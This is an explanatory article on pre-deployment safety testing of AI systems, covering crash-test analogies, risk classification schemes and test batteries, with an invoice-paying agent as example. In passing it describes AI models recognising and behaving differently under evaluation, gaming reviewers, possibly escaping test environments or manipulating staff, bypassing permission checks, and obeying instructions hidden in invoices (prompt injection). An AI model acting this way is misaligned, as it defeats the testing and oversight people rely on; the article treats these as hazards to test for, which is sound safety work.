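# Crash testing AI systems before deployment: how safety test batteries are matched to risk

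## What is a crash test for an AI system?

A crash test for an AI system is a set of trials in which testers deliberately make the system fail, before anyone depends on it, and measure the result against a standard set beforehand. The phrase is an analogy from the car industry. There is no single agreed test; developers, governments and standards bodies each have their own. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, called for an "independent crash test" of AI products in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She was defending a bill in the US Congress under which licensed private verifiers would examine the most powerful models. She argued for the bill partly on the grounds that the tests do not exist yet.

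### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained AI before anyone connects it to tools, data or users. A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and the people who run it. An agent is a system that uses tools to act over several steps, rather than only answering.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle complaints. In one system, the model drafts replies and a clerk reads each one before sending it. In another, the same model works as an agent with access to the payments account and issues refunds without human review. If the model misreads $40 as $4,000, the clerk catches the error in the first system, but the agent in the second pays out the money, even though the model is the same in both. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme example, a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable its model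 is, the system can only label pictures, and Snover credits that safety to the engineer who built it.

A test battery is a fixed set of tests that testers run before deciding whether to release a system. Before each test starts, they choose a pass criterion, which is the result that counts as passing. For the refund agent, one criterion might be that it never pays more than $200 in a thousand attempts to trick it. How demanding the battery should be depends on the system's risk class, a grade for how bad its failures could be and how likely they are.

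A battery also needs stated operating conditions, which are the tasks, users, inputs and surroundings the system is meant for. Engineers call these the operational design domain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that for a self-driving car they include road layout, speed limits and weather. The shop might limit its agent to written requests in English from registered customers.

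Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Red teamers can improvise, so they find failures that nobody had thought to list. Testers can then add those failures to a fixed battery. For example, the attacks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, come from open red-teaming competitions.

### How car crash tests work

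Three American insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the institute began by supporting other people's road-safety work and became an independent research organization a decade later. It opened a crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992 and issued its first crash ratings in 1995.

The original test simulates a collision between two identical cars, each traveling at a little under 40 miles per hour and overlapping by 40 percent of their width. Engineers estimate injuries from instruments inside a dummy, not from visible damage to the car. The car then receives one of four grades, from good to poor. About half of the first vehicles tested were rated marginal or poor. Since the 2013 model year, nearly all have earned a good rating on it, and IIHS has added harder tests as carmakers improved.

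IIHS (2026) estimates that the improvements its tests prompted saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates on real roads for cars with good and worse ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. The total is probably too high, because it attributes the whole rise to the tests, including any improvements that carmakers would have made anyway. The comparison of death rates is more reliable because it checks the laboratory ratings against what happens on the road.

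European buyers had no such ratings until February 4, 1997, when Euro NCAP published its first results. Motoring and consumer groups and the British and Swedish governments backed the testing program. Cars already had to pass legal crash tests, but nobody published the outcomes. Of the seven small cars Euro NCAP tested, the best earned three stars out of four and the popular Rover 100 earned one. The Rover's maker withdrew it from sale within months, according to The AA. Manufacturers protested that four stars were impossible, but a Volvo earned four five months later, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017).

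Car makers know the test protocols in advance. They do not control which cars Euro NCAP selects, and independent laboratories do the testing, as Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* describes. A full assessment normally uses at least six cars and destroys four of them in full-scale crashes. The ratings go beyond the legal requirements, so a car with zero stars still meets the legal standard and can go on sale.

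Since 2026, Euro NCAP has scored each car in four areas, which its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) calls stages. The thresholds for two of them start lower to give carmakers time to adapt.

| Stage | What the tests examine | Needed for five stars in 2026 | Needed from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Seat-belt use, driver attention, speed assistance | 60% | 80% |
| Crash Avoidance | Automatic braking and lane keeping, around cars, cyclists and pedestrians | 70% | 80% |
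| Crash Protection | Injury to people inside and outside the car in an impact | 80% | 80% |
| Post-Crash Safety | Rescue information, emergency calls, getting people out | 80% | 80% |

A car must reach the threshold in every stage, a rule that Euro NCAP calls the "worst score principle". A car with full marks for Crash Protection but 50 percent for Post-Crash Safety can earn at most two stars. However, a surplus of up to five points can move between neighboring stages among the first three. A car that reaches every five-star threshold still drops to four stars if any body region of a dummy shows a red (worst-band) result.

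### What the analogy offers

The most useful practice to borrow from car crash tests is causing failures deliberately under controlled conditions. Just as normal driving reveals little about how a car protects its driver in a crash, ordinary use reveals little about how the refund agent handles a forged receipt or a dead connection. Testers can stage both events in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent touches no real money.

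Crash tests are repeatable. Every car hits the same barrier at the same speed with the same dummy, so a difference in the results comes from the car, and buyers can compare cars. AI testing lacked this consistency for years. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reported that safety evaluations were largely unstandardized and that no mechanism ensured that major models faced the same ones. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024.

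Comparing models has since become routine. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new release and had 78 model reports online in December 2026. That month Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations into one score. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. By design, the index omits harms that depend on judgment, such as bias, or on context, such as breaches of privacy. It can help a shop choose a model, but it doesn't measure whether a refund agent built on that model will leak a customer's address.

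Car crash tests also cover what happens after the crash. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that, under the 2026 rules, powered exterior door handles must still work after an impact and an electric car must isolate its high-voltage battery. Equivalent tests for an AI system would check whether staff can carry on without it and whether anyone can reverse what it did, neither of which is covered by refusal tests.

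Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, focuses more on the institution than on the impacts. He wants an AI body modeled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), with its own laboratory and experts, and funding independent of the firms it tests. He argues that IIHS changed the car industry by publishing results that buyers understood, even though it had no power to compel carmakers. He concedes that the comparison is loose, because a car crash is immediate and visible, while some AI harms may take years to develop and puzzle even specialists.

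### Where the analogy breaks

A car has a narrow purpose, carrying people along roads, so a few standard impacts can represent most of the crashes that kill its occupants. A general-purpose model's uses are too varied for any short list of tests to represent.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) also reports that some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behavior accordingly, whereas sheet steel crumples the same way whether or not anyone is measuring. AI test results may also stay valid for less time. A Euro NCAP rating stands for up to six years, because the structure of a car changes little after sale and Euro NCAP reviews significant updates. Developers revise AI models far more often, and users can adapt them after release.

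Euro NCAP can share its protocols with carmakers because a carmaker that knows the test must still build a stronger car to pass it. An AI model that has trained on the test questions may have learned only the answers, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

Korzekwa (2023) makes a general argument for such doubts in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts. He observes that many policy proposals assume a developer builds an AI, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He thinks this approach fails for advanced AI for two reasons.

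One problem is that nobody can yet reliably judge a finished AI by examining it or watching it in tests. In one experiment, human reviewers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, and it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. In another, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He moved each new mutant into a separate test environment, measured how fast it copied itself, and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stopped copying themselves while inside it.

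The other difference is timing. A faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road, but a capable AI might escape its test environment by exploiting a hardware flaw or manipulating the people who work on it. A decision about whether to release it would then come too late. Korzekwa presented this as a forecast and supported it with modest examples, such as a program that exploited a video game glitch to raise its score. The forecast seems less speculative now. When Artificial Analysis introduced its index, it noted that recent incidents had shown models pursuing whatever goal they are given persistently and resourcefully, "often with harmful side effects on the way".

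Korzekwa objected to relying on product-style rules alone, but he thought they might well form part of a good mixture, especially early on.

Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, argues that a system can be called safe only if there is a statement of what it must and must not do. The maker of a metal rod, for example, rates it for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures. Engineers can test each figure, and a rod that bends too far has failed. Language models come with no such specification. Testers can check them for known faults, but without one, no result counts as failing, so none counts as passing. On this view, a valid claim of safety would name the use, show that the model had passed a relevant standard for it, and rule out other uses.

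One reader of Manheim's essay objected that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, though no standard exists for bears. Another argued that if skilled testers try to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is evidence of safety even without a specification. Both objections are fair, and Manheim partly conceded by suggesting a narrower title, which claims only that nobody can call a system safe in some respect without being able to say what unsafe would look like in that respect. This narrower claim is enough for certification, because a certificate has to state what the system passed.

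### Testing against stated conditions

The best reply to both arguments is to test the deployed system rather than the model. McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns what a general model can do, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in its place of use. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the force it can apply must be limited. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. An engineer who knows where the robot will work can define failure for that setting and test for it. Similarly, Khlaaf's *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (2023) proposes an operational design domain for AI as the basis for assessing its risks.

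How strict a pass criterion must be also depends on context. Safety engineers often aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. In November 2026 Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 5.7 percent chance of breaking the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4 percent chance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are not directly comparable with the engineering target, because an attack is not an ordinary operation. Whether 1.4 percent is tolerable depends on who can use the model and what other obstacles would keep them from turning an answer into a weapon.

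The reply works for the refund agent because the shop knows the customers, the spending limit and the account, and can test the agent against all three. Good specifications are harder to write for more complicated systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still lists both defining a system's purpose and verifying that the system meets it as research problems.

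The reply does not cover a general-purpose model that anyone may download and put to any use. Car engineers sometimes face a smaller version of this problem when they try to certify a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. An electric motor can be used in far fewer ways than a language model, but McDermid and colleagues report that certifying one this way is still difficult, because a designer might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle, and the analysis has to allow for every arrangement.

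It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, since a criminal ignores the operating conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email itself can be ordinary, and the model that writes it never sees the page behind the link, so it could refuse reliably only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email filters, but make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures do belong in the model and that the right place varies from case to case. A developer who sells a model to anyone who wants it therefore still has to test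 the model by itself, for dangerous abilities and for how well its refusals hold, without knowing where it will be deployed.

Korzekwa's two objections still apply to the most capable systems. Stating the operating conditions does not prevent harm during training or testing, before the system has an operator to state them. And if an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, testers can reproduce the shop, the customers and the spending limit exactly and still not see how it will act in ordinary use.

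## How is a system put into a risk class?

Nobody can directly observe how severe or frequent a system's failures will be before it is in use. People therefore assign its risk class using criteria they can observe: what the system is for, what would follow from a mistake, what it can access, how much it does without human involvement, or how capable its model is. Different criteria often put the same system in different classes.

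A manufacturing company might run two AI systems on the same model. A document assistant answers employees' questions from internal policies, manuals, minutes and sales reports. It can read and summarize files, but it can't change them or send anything outside the company. An invoice agent reads each supplier invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order and pays it. A manager must approve invoices above $10,000, and the agent pays the rest without asking.

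### Intended use

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's class depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law. The main difficulty is deciding whether a system is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws already require an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The Act exempts some listed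 uses, such as narrow procedural tasks.

The purpose is whatever the provider, usually the company that built the system, states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider also classifies the system, under the supervision of national authorities, so it has a reason to describe its product narrowly. In its draft guidelines, the Commission tries to remove the advantage of doing so by treating high-risk uses as intended if a provider markets a system for every kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. A customer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's obligations. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems.

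Having a person check a system's output does not lower its risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that oversight is one of the obligations that come with high-risk status. Software that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every ranking.

### Consequence of failure

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) start from the harm that a failure would probably cause and propose four risk tiers for agents.

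| Tier | Likely consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems |
| High | Significant but recoverable | Code deployment, hiring and personnel work, managing financial accounts |
| Moderate | Limited | Content generation, research assistance, scheduling |
| Low | Easily verified | Information retrieval, drafting that a person reviews |

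The upper three tiers depend on the size of the harm and whether anyone can repair it, while Low depends on how easily a person can check the output, so a system can fit two tiers. An agent that drafts clinical notes for a doctor to approve fits Critical because it works in healthcare, but it also fits Low because a person reviews its drafts. Syed and colleagues rate such an agent Critical in their worked example. In effect, they grade the harm that would follow if the doctor missed an error, and the review does not lower the rating. This is safer because a doctor who has approved hundreds of correct notes may stop reading them closely.

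They worry most about companies that keep using safeguards suited to Low uses when they move into High or Critical ones, often because deployment moves faster than risk assessment. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the wider framework built on these tiers.

### Access and reversibility

An access class grades a system by what it can read, change or reach. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, the university's guide to classifying its AI systems, has three tiers that combine access with other features:

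- **Low:** the system searches and summarizes low-risk data for internal use, and outsiders never deal with it.
- **Moderate:** it uses internal business data to inform decisions, or calls tools within a defined workflow.
- **High:** it can act on sensitive data such as health records, work across the university's main systems without human oversight, or do things that are hard or impossible to reverse.

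Each tier covers systems with "any of the following" features, so a single High feature puts a system in the High tier. Taken literally, the same wording in the Low tier would make an agent that permanently deletes harmless files both Low and High. The tiers make sense only if each system is assigned to the highest one it fits.

Stanford also gives each system a deployment category, based on where it acts and who receives its output. The main danger from an individual's assistant is that sensitive data leaves the university through it. An agent inside a department's workflow may misuse its privileges on a large scale. A chatbot that talks to the public may expose the university to legal claims.

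*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI published in September 2025, considers three factors separately: the stakes, whether an agent's actions can be reversed, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Stakes are high if the agent can see sensitive personal data or alter critical systems, and low if it only summarizes or schedules. Its actions are irreversible if it starts financial transactions, deletes data or sends messages. Its affordances are constrained if it uses predefined tools and workflows, and unconstrained if it chooses and combines tools as it goes or remembers earlier sessions.

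The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists ten risk factors instead of setting tiers. Five affect how bad a failure would be: how much error the work can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether those actions are reversible. The other five affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, whether an outside party supplies it, and the complexity of the whole system. External systems appear in both groups because an agent connected to the web can leak data and can also pick up hostile instructions.

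Each company has to turn these factors into classes itself. IMDA gives the example of Dayos, an automation company, which scored every type of request to its IT help desk on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

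Dayos classified actions rather than agents, so one agent can fall under several classes. The invoice agent could likewise pay a regular supplier on its own but hand over any invoice with new bank details to a person.

### Autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by how far its developers designed it to work without its user. The five levels are named after the user's role.

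| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent or switch it off |

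On this account, a developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy independently of what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools might stop for advice at every stage. A developer can therefore lower an agent's autonomy without weakening its model.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find the level, testers would let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add help until it reached a chosen success rate. One weakness is that this procedure partly measures competence. An unreliable agent that never consults anyone would fail the solo round and could receive a lower level, even though nothing stops it from acting alone.

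### Capability of the model

The companies that build the most capable models also grade the model itself. They name a dangerous ability in advance, test for it, and take stricter precautions if the model has it. Feng and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2024 policy placed models with "low-level autonomous capabilities" among those posing "significantly higher risk". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used as a threshold the ability to complete certain long tasks alone, such as AI research.

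In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of experts convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain why developers rely on tests of a model's abilities. These tests are fairly simple to run, and they avoid having to estimate how likely a harm is, which is uncertain. However, a model's abilities can be uneven, so the tests may miss a dangerous one. The results also show only the minimum a model can do, because better tools or methods may later get more out of it. And the danger depends on who might misuse the model and how skilled they are, which governments are often better placed to judge than developers.

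Feng and colleagues also object that pass-or-fail thresholds can separate agents that pose similar risks. For example, an agent that can earn money by itself would cross the threshold, but one that needs its user to click "approve" first would not.

### Two systems under each scheme

| Ground | Scheme | Document assistant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
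| Consequence | Syed and colleagues | Low | High |
| Access and reversibility | Stanford | Moderate | High |
| Access and reversibility | Partnership on AI | Low stakes, nothing to reverse, constrained | High stakes, irreversible, constrained |
| Access and reversibility | IMDA | Main concern is confidential data | Main concerns are errors, irreversible payments and hostile invoices |
| Autonomy | Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 4 |
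| Capability | Developers' thresholds | Same class as the agent | Same class as the assistant |

The AI Act puts both systems in the same class because neither use is on its list of high-risk uses. The high-risk category covers threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to the company's finances. If managers began using the document assistant to decide whom to promote, it could become high-risk without any change to its software, because promotion decisions are on the list.

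Model capability can't distinguish the two systems either, because they use the same model. A capability grade would still be useful for other purposes, such as judging what the model could do if an attacker took it over.

The invoice agent's risk class is uncertain even within a single scheme. Syed and colleagues list financial account management under High, which they define as significant but recoverable harm. But a payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and Partnership on AI lists financial transactions as irreversible. If the company could not get its money back, the agent would fit the definition of Critical, even though financial account management is listed under High.

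The document assistant's risk class depends on the data it handles. Looking up information is Low by consequence, but the assistant is Moderate under Stanford's scheme because managers use the sales reports for decisions. If the company added personnel files, the assistant would also be high-stakes under Partnership on AI's scheme because it would have access to sensitive personal data, even though the scheme treats its summarizing as low-stakes.

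Ranking systems by autonomy alone can even reverse their order of risk. If the company set the assistant to write a digest of new documents every night without human involvement, it would be at Level 5, above the invoice agent, even though the worst it could do is write a bad digest. IMDA avoids this problem by distinguishing an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. High autonomy is most dangerous when the action-space is also large.

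### Combining the grounds

The company still needs one class for each system, because the class determines which tests the system gets. To combine the entries in the table, the company first has to convert them to a common scale, which requires judgment. It can't average them as they are, because the AI Act's high-risk status is a yes or a no, and the autonomy levels only give an order, so Level 4 does not mean twice the risk of Level 2.

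The simplest rule is to take the highest grade. Stanford's tiers and Euro NCAP's worst score principle for cars both work this way. Mild hazards can't offset a severe one, and asking an extra question can never lower the class. But too many systems end up in the top class. If a single personnel file puts the document assistant in the High class, it gets the same treatment as the invoice agent. Staff who see the label everywhere may also stop taking it seriously.

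Adding or averaging scores counts every factor, but it can hide the worst one. Suppose the company scores the invoice agent from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe) on each of IMDA's factors and treats an average below 2.5 as Low, 2.5 to just under 3.5 as Moderate, and 3.5 or more as High. IMDA sets no scores or cutoffs, so these are invented.

| Factors affecting severity | Score | Factors affecting likelihood | Score |
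|---|---|---|---|
| Little tolerance for error | 4 | Autonomy | 2 |
| Sensitive data | 2 | Task complexity | 1 |
| Access to external systems | 3 | Exposure to external systems | 3 |
| Scope of actions | 2 | Outside supplier | 1 |
| Irreversible actions | 5 | System complexity | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.2** | **Average** | **1.6** |

The agent averages 3.2 on the severity factors alone, which makes it Moderate. Across all ten factors it averages 2.4, which makes it Low. It can still send money that the company cannot recover, but the 5 it scores for that is now one of ten equally weighted scores, and the low scores pull the average down. Using the highest score instead of the average would make the agent High in both cases.

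A company that averages a system's risk scores can add a floor so that the average doesn't hide one high score. For example, any score of 5 could put the system in the High class whatever its other scores, much as a single red result keeps a car from getting five stars.

A risk matrix rates severity and likelihood separately. Each row is a degree of harm, each column is a range of probabilities, and the cell where they meet gives the risk class. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, a minor harm is acceptable at a probability of 85 percent but not at 95 percent, and a serious harm is acceptable at 1 percent but not at 5 percent.

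Figures like these imply a judgment about how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose the cutoff for each harm marks the same expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). The cutoff lies between 85 and 95 percent for the minor harm and between 1 and 5 percent for the serious one, so the serious harm must count as between 17 (0.85 ÷ 0.05) and 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01) times as bad. Outsiders can work out this ratio from a published matrix and dispute it.

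A matrix needs probabilities, which nobody knows well for a new agent. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer that puts borderline systems in the higher tier. If the High tier starts at a 5 percent chance of serious harm and the estimate could be wrong by two percentage points, a system estimated at 3.5 percent belongs in High. They recommend larger buffers in the higher tiers, where a mistake does more harm. When the uncertainty is too great for numbers, they would grade each system by how far it could bring about a set of written scenarios. They would grade by capability alone only when scenarios can't be used either.

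The highest-grade rule suits the invoice agent at first, because the company knows payments are hard to recover but does not know how often the agent will make mistakes. Once the company has several months of records, it could use a matrix to justify a lower class for small payments to regular suppliers.

### Fixed tiers and moving systems

All of these rules grade a system as it is on the day of the assessment. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Towards Adaptive Categories* that fixed tiers suit agents badly because agents keep changing. Developers update the model, connect new tools and feed in new data. If the manufacturing company lets its document assistant send summaries by email, the model and its purpose stay the same, but the assistant can now send confidential figures to a competitor.

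A system can also move to a different risk class without any technical change. Engin and Hand describe medical software that at first only advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they rarely overrule it, so in practice it makes the decision. The hospital still has only the safeguards it chose for an advisory tool.

One proposal is to track each system along three continuous dimensions: how much authority it has to decide, how independently it operates, and how responsibility is divided among the people and organizations involved. Regulators could then set cutoffs on these dimensions and adjust them as evidence accumulates. Banks already do this with credit scores, raising or lowering the score they require as the economy changes.

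Engin and Hand accept that regulators still need categories and that changing the cutoffs too often would cause confusion. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet developed validated measures of the three dimensions, so a company can't place its agent on them precisely.

The main argument for definite tiers is that people can enforce them. Caputo and colleagues, writing about the most advanced models, point out that a clear threshold triggers precautions that a company has committed to in advance. A company that waits for a problem before deciding how much risk is too much will be under pressure from competitors when it decides. Outsiders can also check whether a system crossed a published threshold and whether the company responded.

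They handle changes in a model's risk class by classifying it before, during, and after training, and again after release if it gains new abilities or attackers find new methods. Stanford likewise requires its staff to update a system's class as its capabilities change. Feng and colleagues propose that an agent's certificate lapse when its tools or surroundings change, though renewal can be quick if the change is minor.

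The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Engin and Hand suggest using the AI Act's tiers as a baseline and tracking movement within them. The remaining question is who may move a cutoff. An adjustable cutoff lets a regulator respond to new evidence, but it could also let a company relax the cutoff just as its own agent approaches it. Engin and Hand would make the process for changing cutoffs transparent, but transparency offers little protection if the company controls that process.

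The company could assign the invoice agent a risk class and list the changes that would require reassessing it, such as a higher payment limit, a new tool or permission to add suppliers. These changes all appear in the agent's settings. The company also needs to track how often the manager refuses large invoices, because the settings do not show whether the manager has begun approving them without reading them.

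## How does the class decide which tests are run?

Someone has to assign tests to each risk class before the class can determine which tests are run. Aircraft and car engineers use published tables that list what a developer must show, or which methods to use, at each level of risk. No table for AI has the same authority yet, but two designs from 2026 borrow the idea, and a company can build its own test battery similarly.

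### Tables in aviation and cars

Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a guidance document that aviation regulators recognized in 2013. A separate safety assessment first gives each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Each objective is something the developer must demonstrate, such as that the finished program meets its requirements. The evidence can come from tests or reviews.

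The totals below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and the last column draws on Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018), a NASA analysis of the guidance.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the level adds to the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | More independent checks, and closer scrutiny of the testing itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Independent checks, and tests that take every decision in the code both ways |
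| C | Major | 62 | Detailed design requirements, and tests that run every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The program meets its main requirements and copes with abnormal inputs |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Level C has 36 more objectives than Level D, while Levels B and A together add only nine. But Levels B and A also require someone who did not do the work to check many things that developers can verify themselves at Level C, so counting objectives understates how much stricter the top levels are.

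Cars have a similar standard, ISO 26262, which grades each component from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade reflects how badly a fault could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether drivers could control it. A potentially fatal fault in a common situation gets a D if drivers would struggle to control the car, but a B if they could do so easily.

Instead of counting objectives, ISO 26262 lists methods and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each grade. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation either way. Rapita Systems gives this row for fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose, in tests of single software units:

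| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |

Testing against the requirements, by contrast, gets "++" at every grade. The marks also depend on the stage of work. When engineers test how the units work together, fault injection becomes highly recommended one grade earlier, at grade C, according to Parasoft, another toolmaker.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard and assessed how many would still work for software that learns from examples, giving highly recommended methods double weight. If engineers could not write a complete specification, only about half of the testing methods remained usable, even when they could follow the model's workings. If they had a complete specification but could not follow the model's workings, 97 percent of the testing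 methods remained usable, compared with only 26 percent of the verification methods, such as inspecting the code.

A missing specification is a much bigger obstacle to testing than an opaque model. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but the manufacturing company from the previous section can say what a correct payment is, so it can use most of the engineers' methods on its invoice agent.

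An AI testing scheme should do more than copy a table of tests for each risk class. DO-178C covers only whether software meets its requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that this makes an aircraft safe only because a separate process has already identified the hazards and written them into the requirements. Without that process, a developer's system could pass every test even though the developer had overlooked the worst hazard.

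### From a hazard to a test

Car engineers begin with a hazard, set a safety goal that would prevent it, turn the goal into increasingly specific requirements, and test whether the car meets them. One hazard is that the invoice agent pays money the company does not owe. The matching safety goal is that the agent pays only the right amount, for goods the company ordered, to the supplier's verified account.

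Testers next work out how the hazard could occur. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into five stages: perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting on the result, and learning. Going through the stages in turn helps testers find causes they might otherwise miss.

| Stage | How the agent could pay money the company does not owe | Test |
|---|---|---|
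| Perceive | It obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice to use new bank details | Hide such instructions in otherwise genuine invoices |
| Plan | It splits a $15,000 invoice into two payments, so that neither needs the manager's approval | Submit urgent invoices above the $10,000 limit while the manager is away |
| Act | The connection drops after a payment, so it pays again | Cut the connection just after it sends a payment |
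| Reflect | It ignores a warning that the account name does not match the supplier | Have a simulated bank return that warning |
| Learn | After an update, it stops comparing invoices with purchase orders | Repeat the earlier tests on the updated version |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists situations to check this against, including conflicting instructions, out-of-date data, slow responses from the person who should take over, and communication failures between agents. For the invoice agent, out-of-date data could mean a purchase order that the company has canceled but not yet removed from its records.

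Testers then set a pass criterion for each test. For the dropped connection, the criterion could be that exactly one payment leaves the account, no matter when the connection fails. Hsu and colleagues call these minimum results "floors" and would fail an agent that misses one, even if its average is high.

A criterion also has to cover how the agent reached its result. An agent that gets around a permission check and then pays the right supplier has completed its task, but it has also shown that the check can be bypassed. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend recording rule violations at every step as well as the final outcome. They would use ordinary software to check firm rules, such as a payment limit, and keep AI judges for matters of degree, because these judges can accept a plausible explanation for an unsafe action.

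A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. For example, the agent might reject every forged invoice only because the testers gave all the forgeries the same odd date format. It could then miss real forgeries, which would not have that flaw. Salay and Czarnecki propose that testers examine why a system passed or failed, although this is difficult when they can't interpret the model.

Finally, the company records the hazards that no test covers. For example, an employee might enter a false purchase order while a friend sends a matching invoice. The agent would be following its rules correctly when it paid the invoice, so no test of the agent would reveal the fraud. The record should name the control that addresses this hazard, such as having a second person approve purchase orders.

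A list of hazards leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Salay and Czarnecki suggest arguing that these cases are unlikely to matter for safety, and adding a detector that recognizes unfamiliar situations and triggers an emergency fallback. The detector also needs to be tested.

### How results become evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It connects each hazard to a safety goal, the goal to requirements, and the requirements to test results, so a reader can trace any result back to its hazard.

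Holloway and Graydon describe the parts of such an argument. For the invoice agent, the conclusion might be that it is acceptably safe to pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 without review. The premises would include that it does not pay twice and does not obey instructions hidden in invoices, with test records as evidence for each. The argument also needs a warrant, the reason those premises are enough to support the conclusion. It must also state its assumptions, for example that the simulated bank behaves like the real one.

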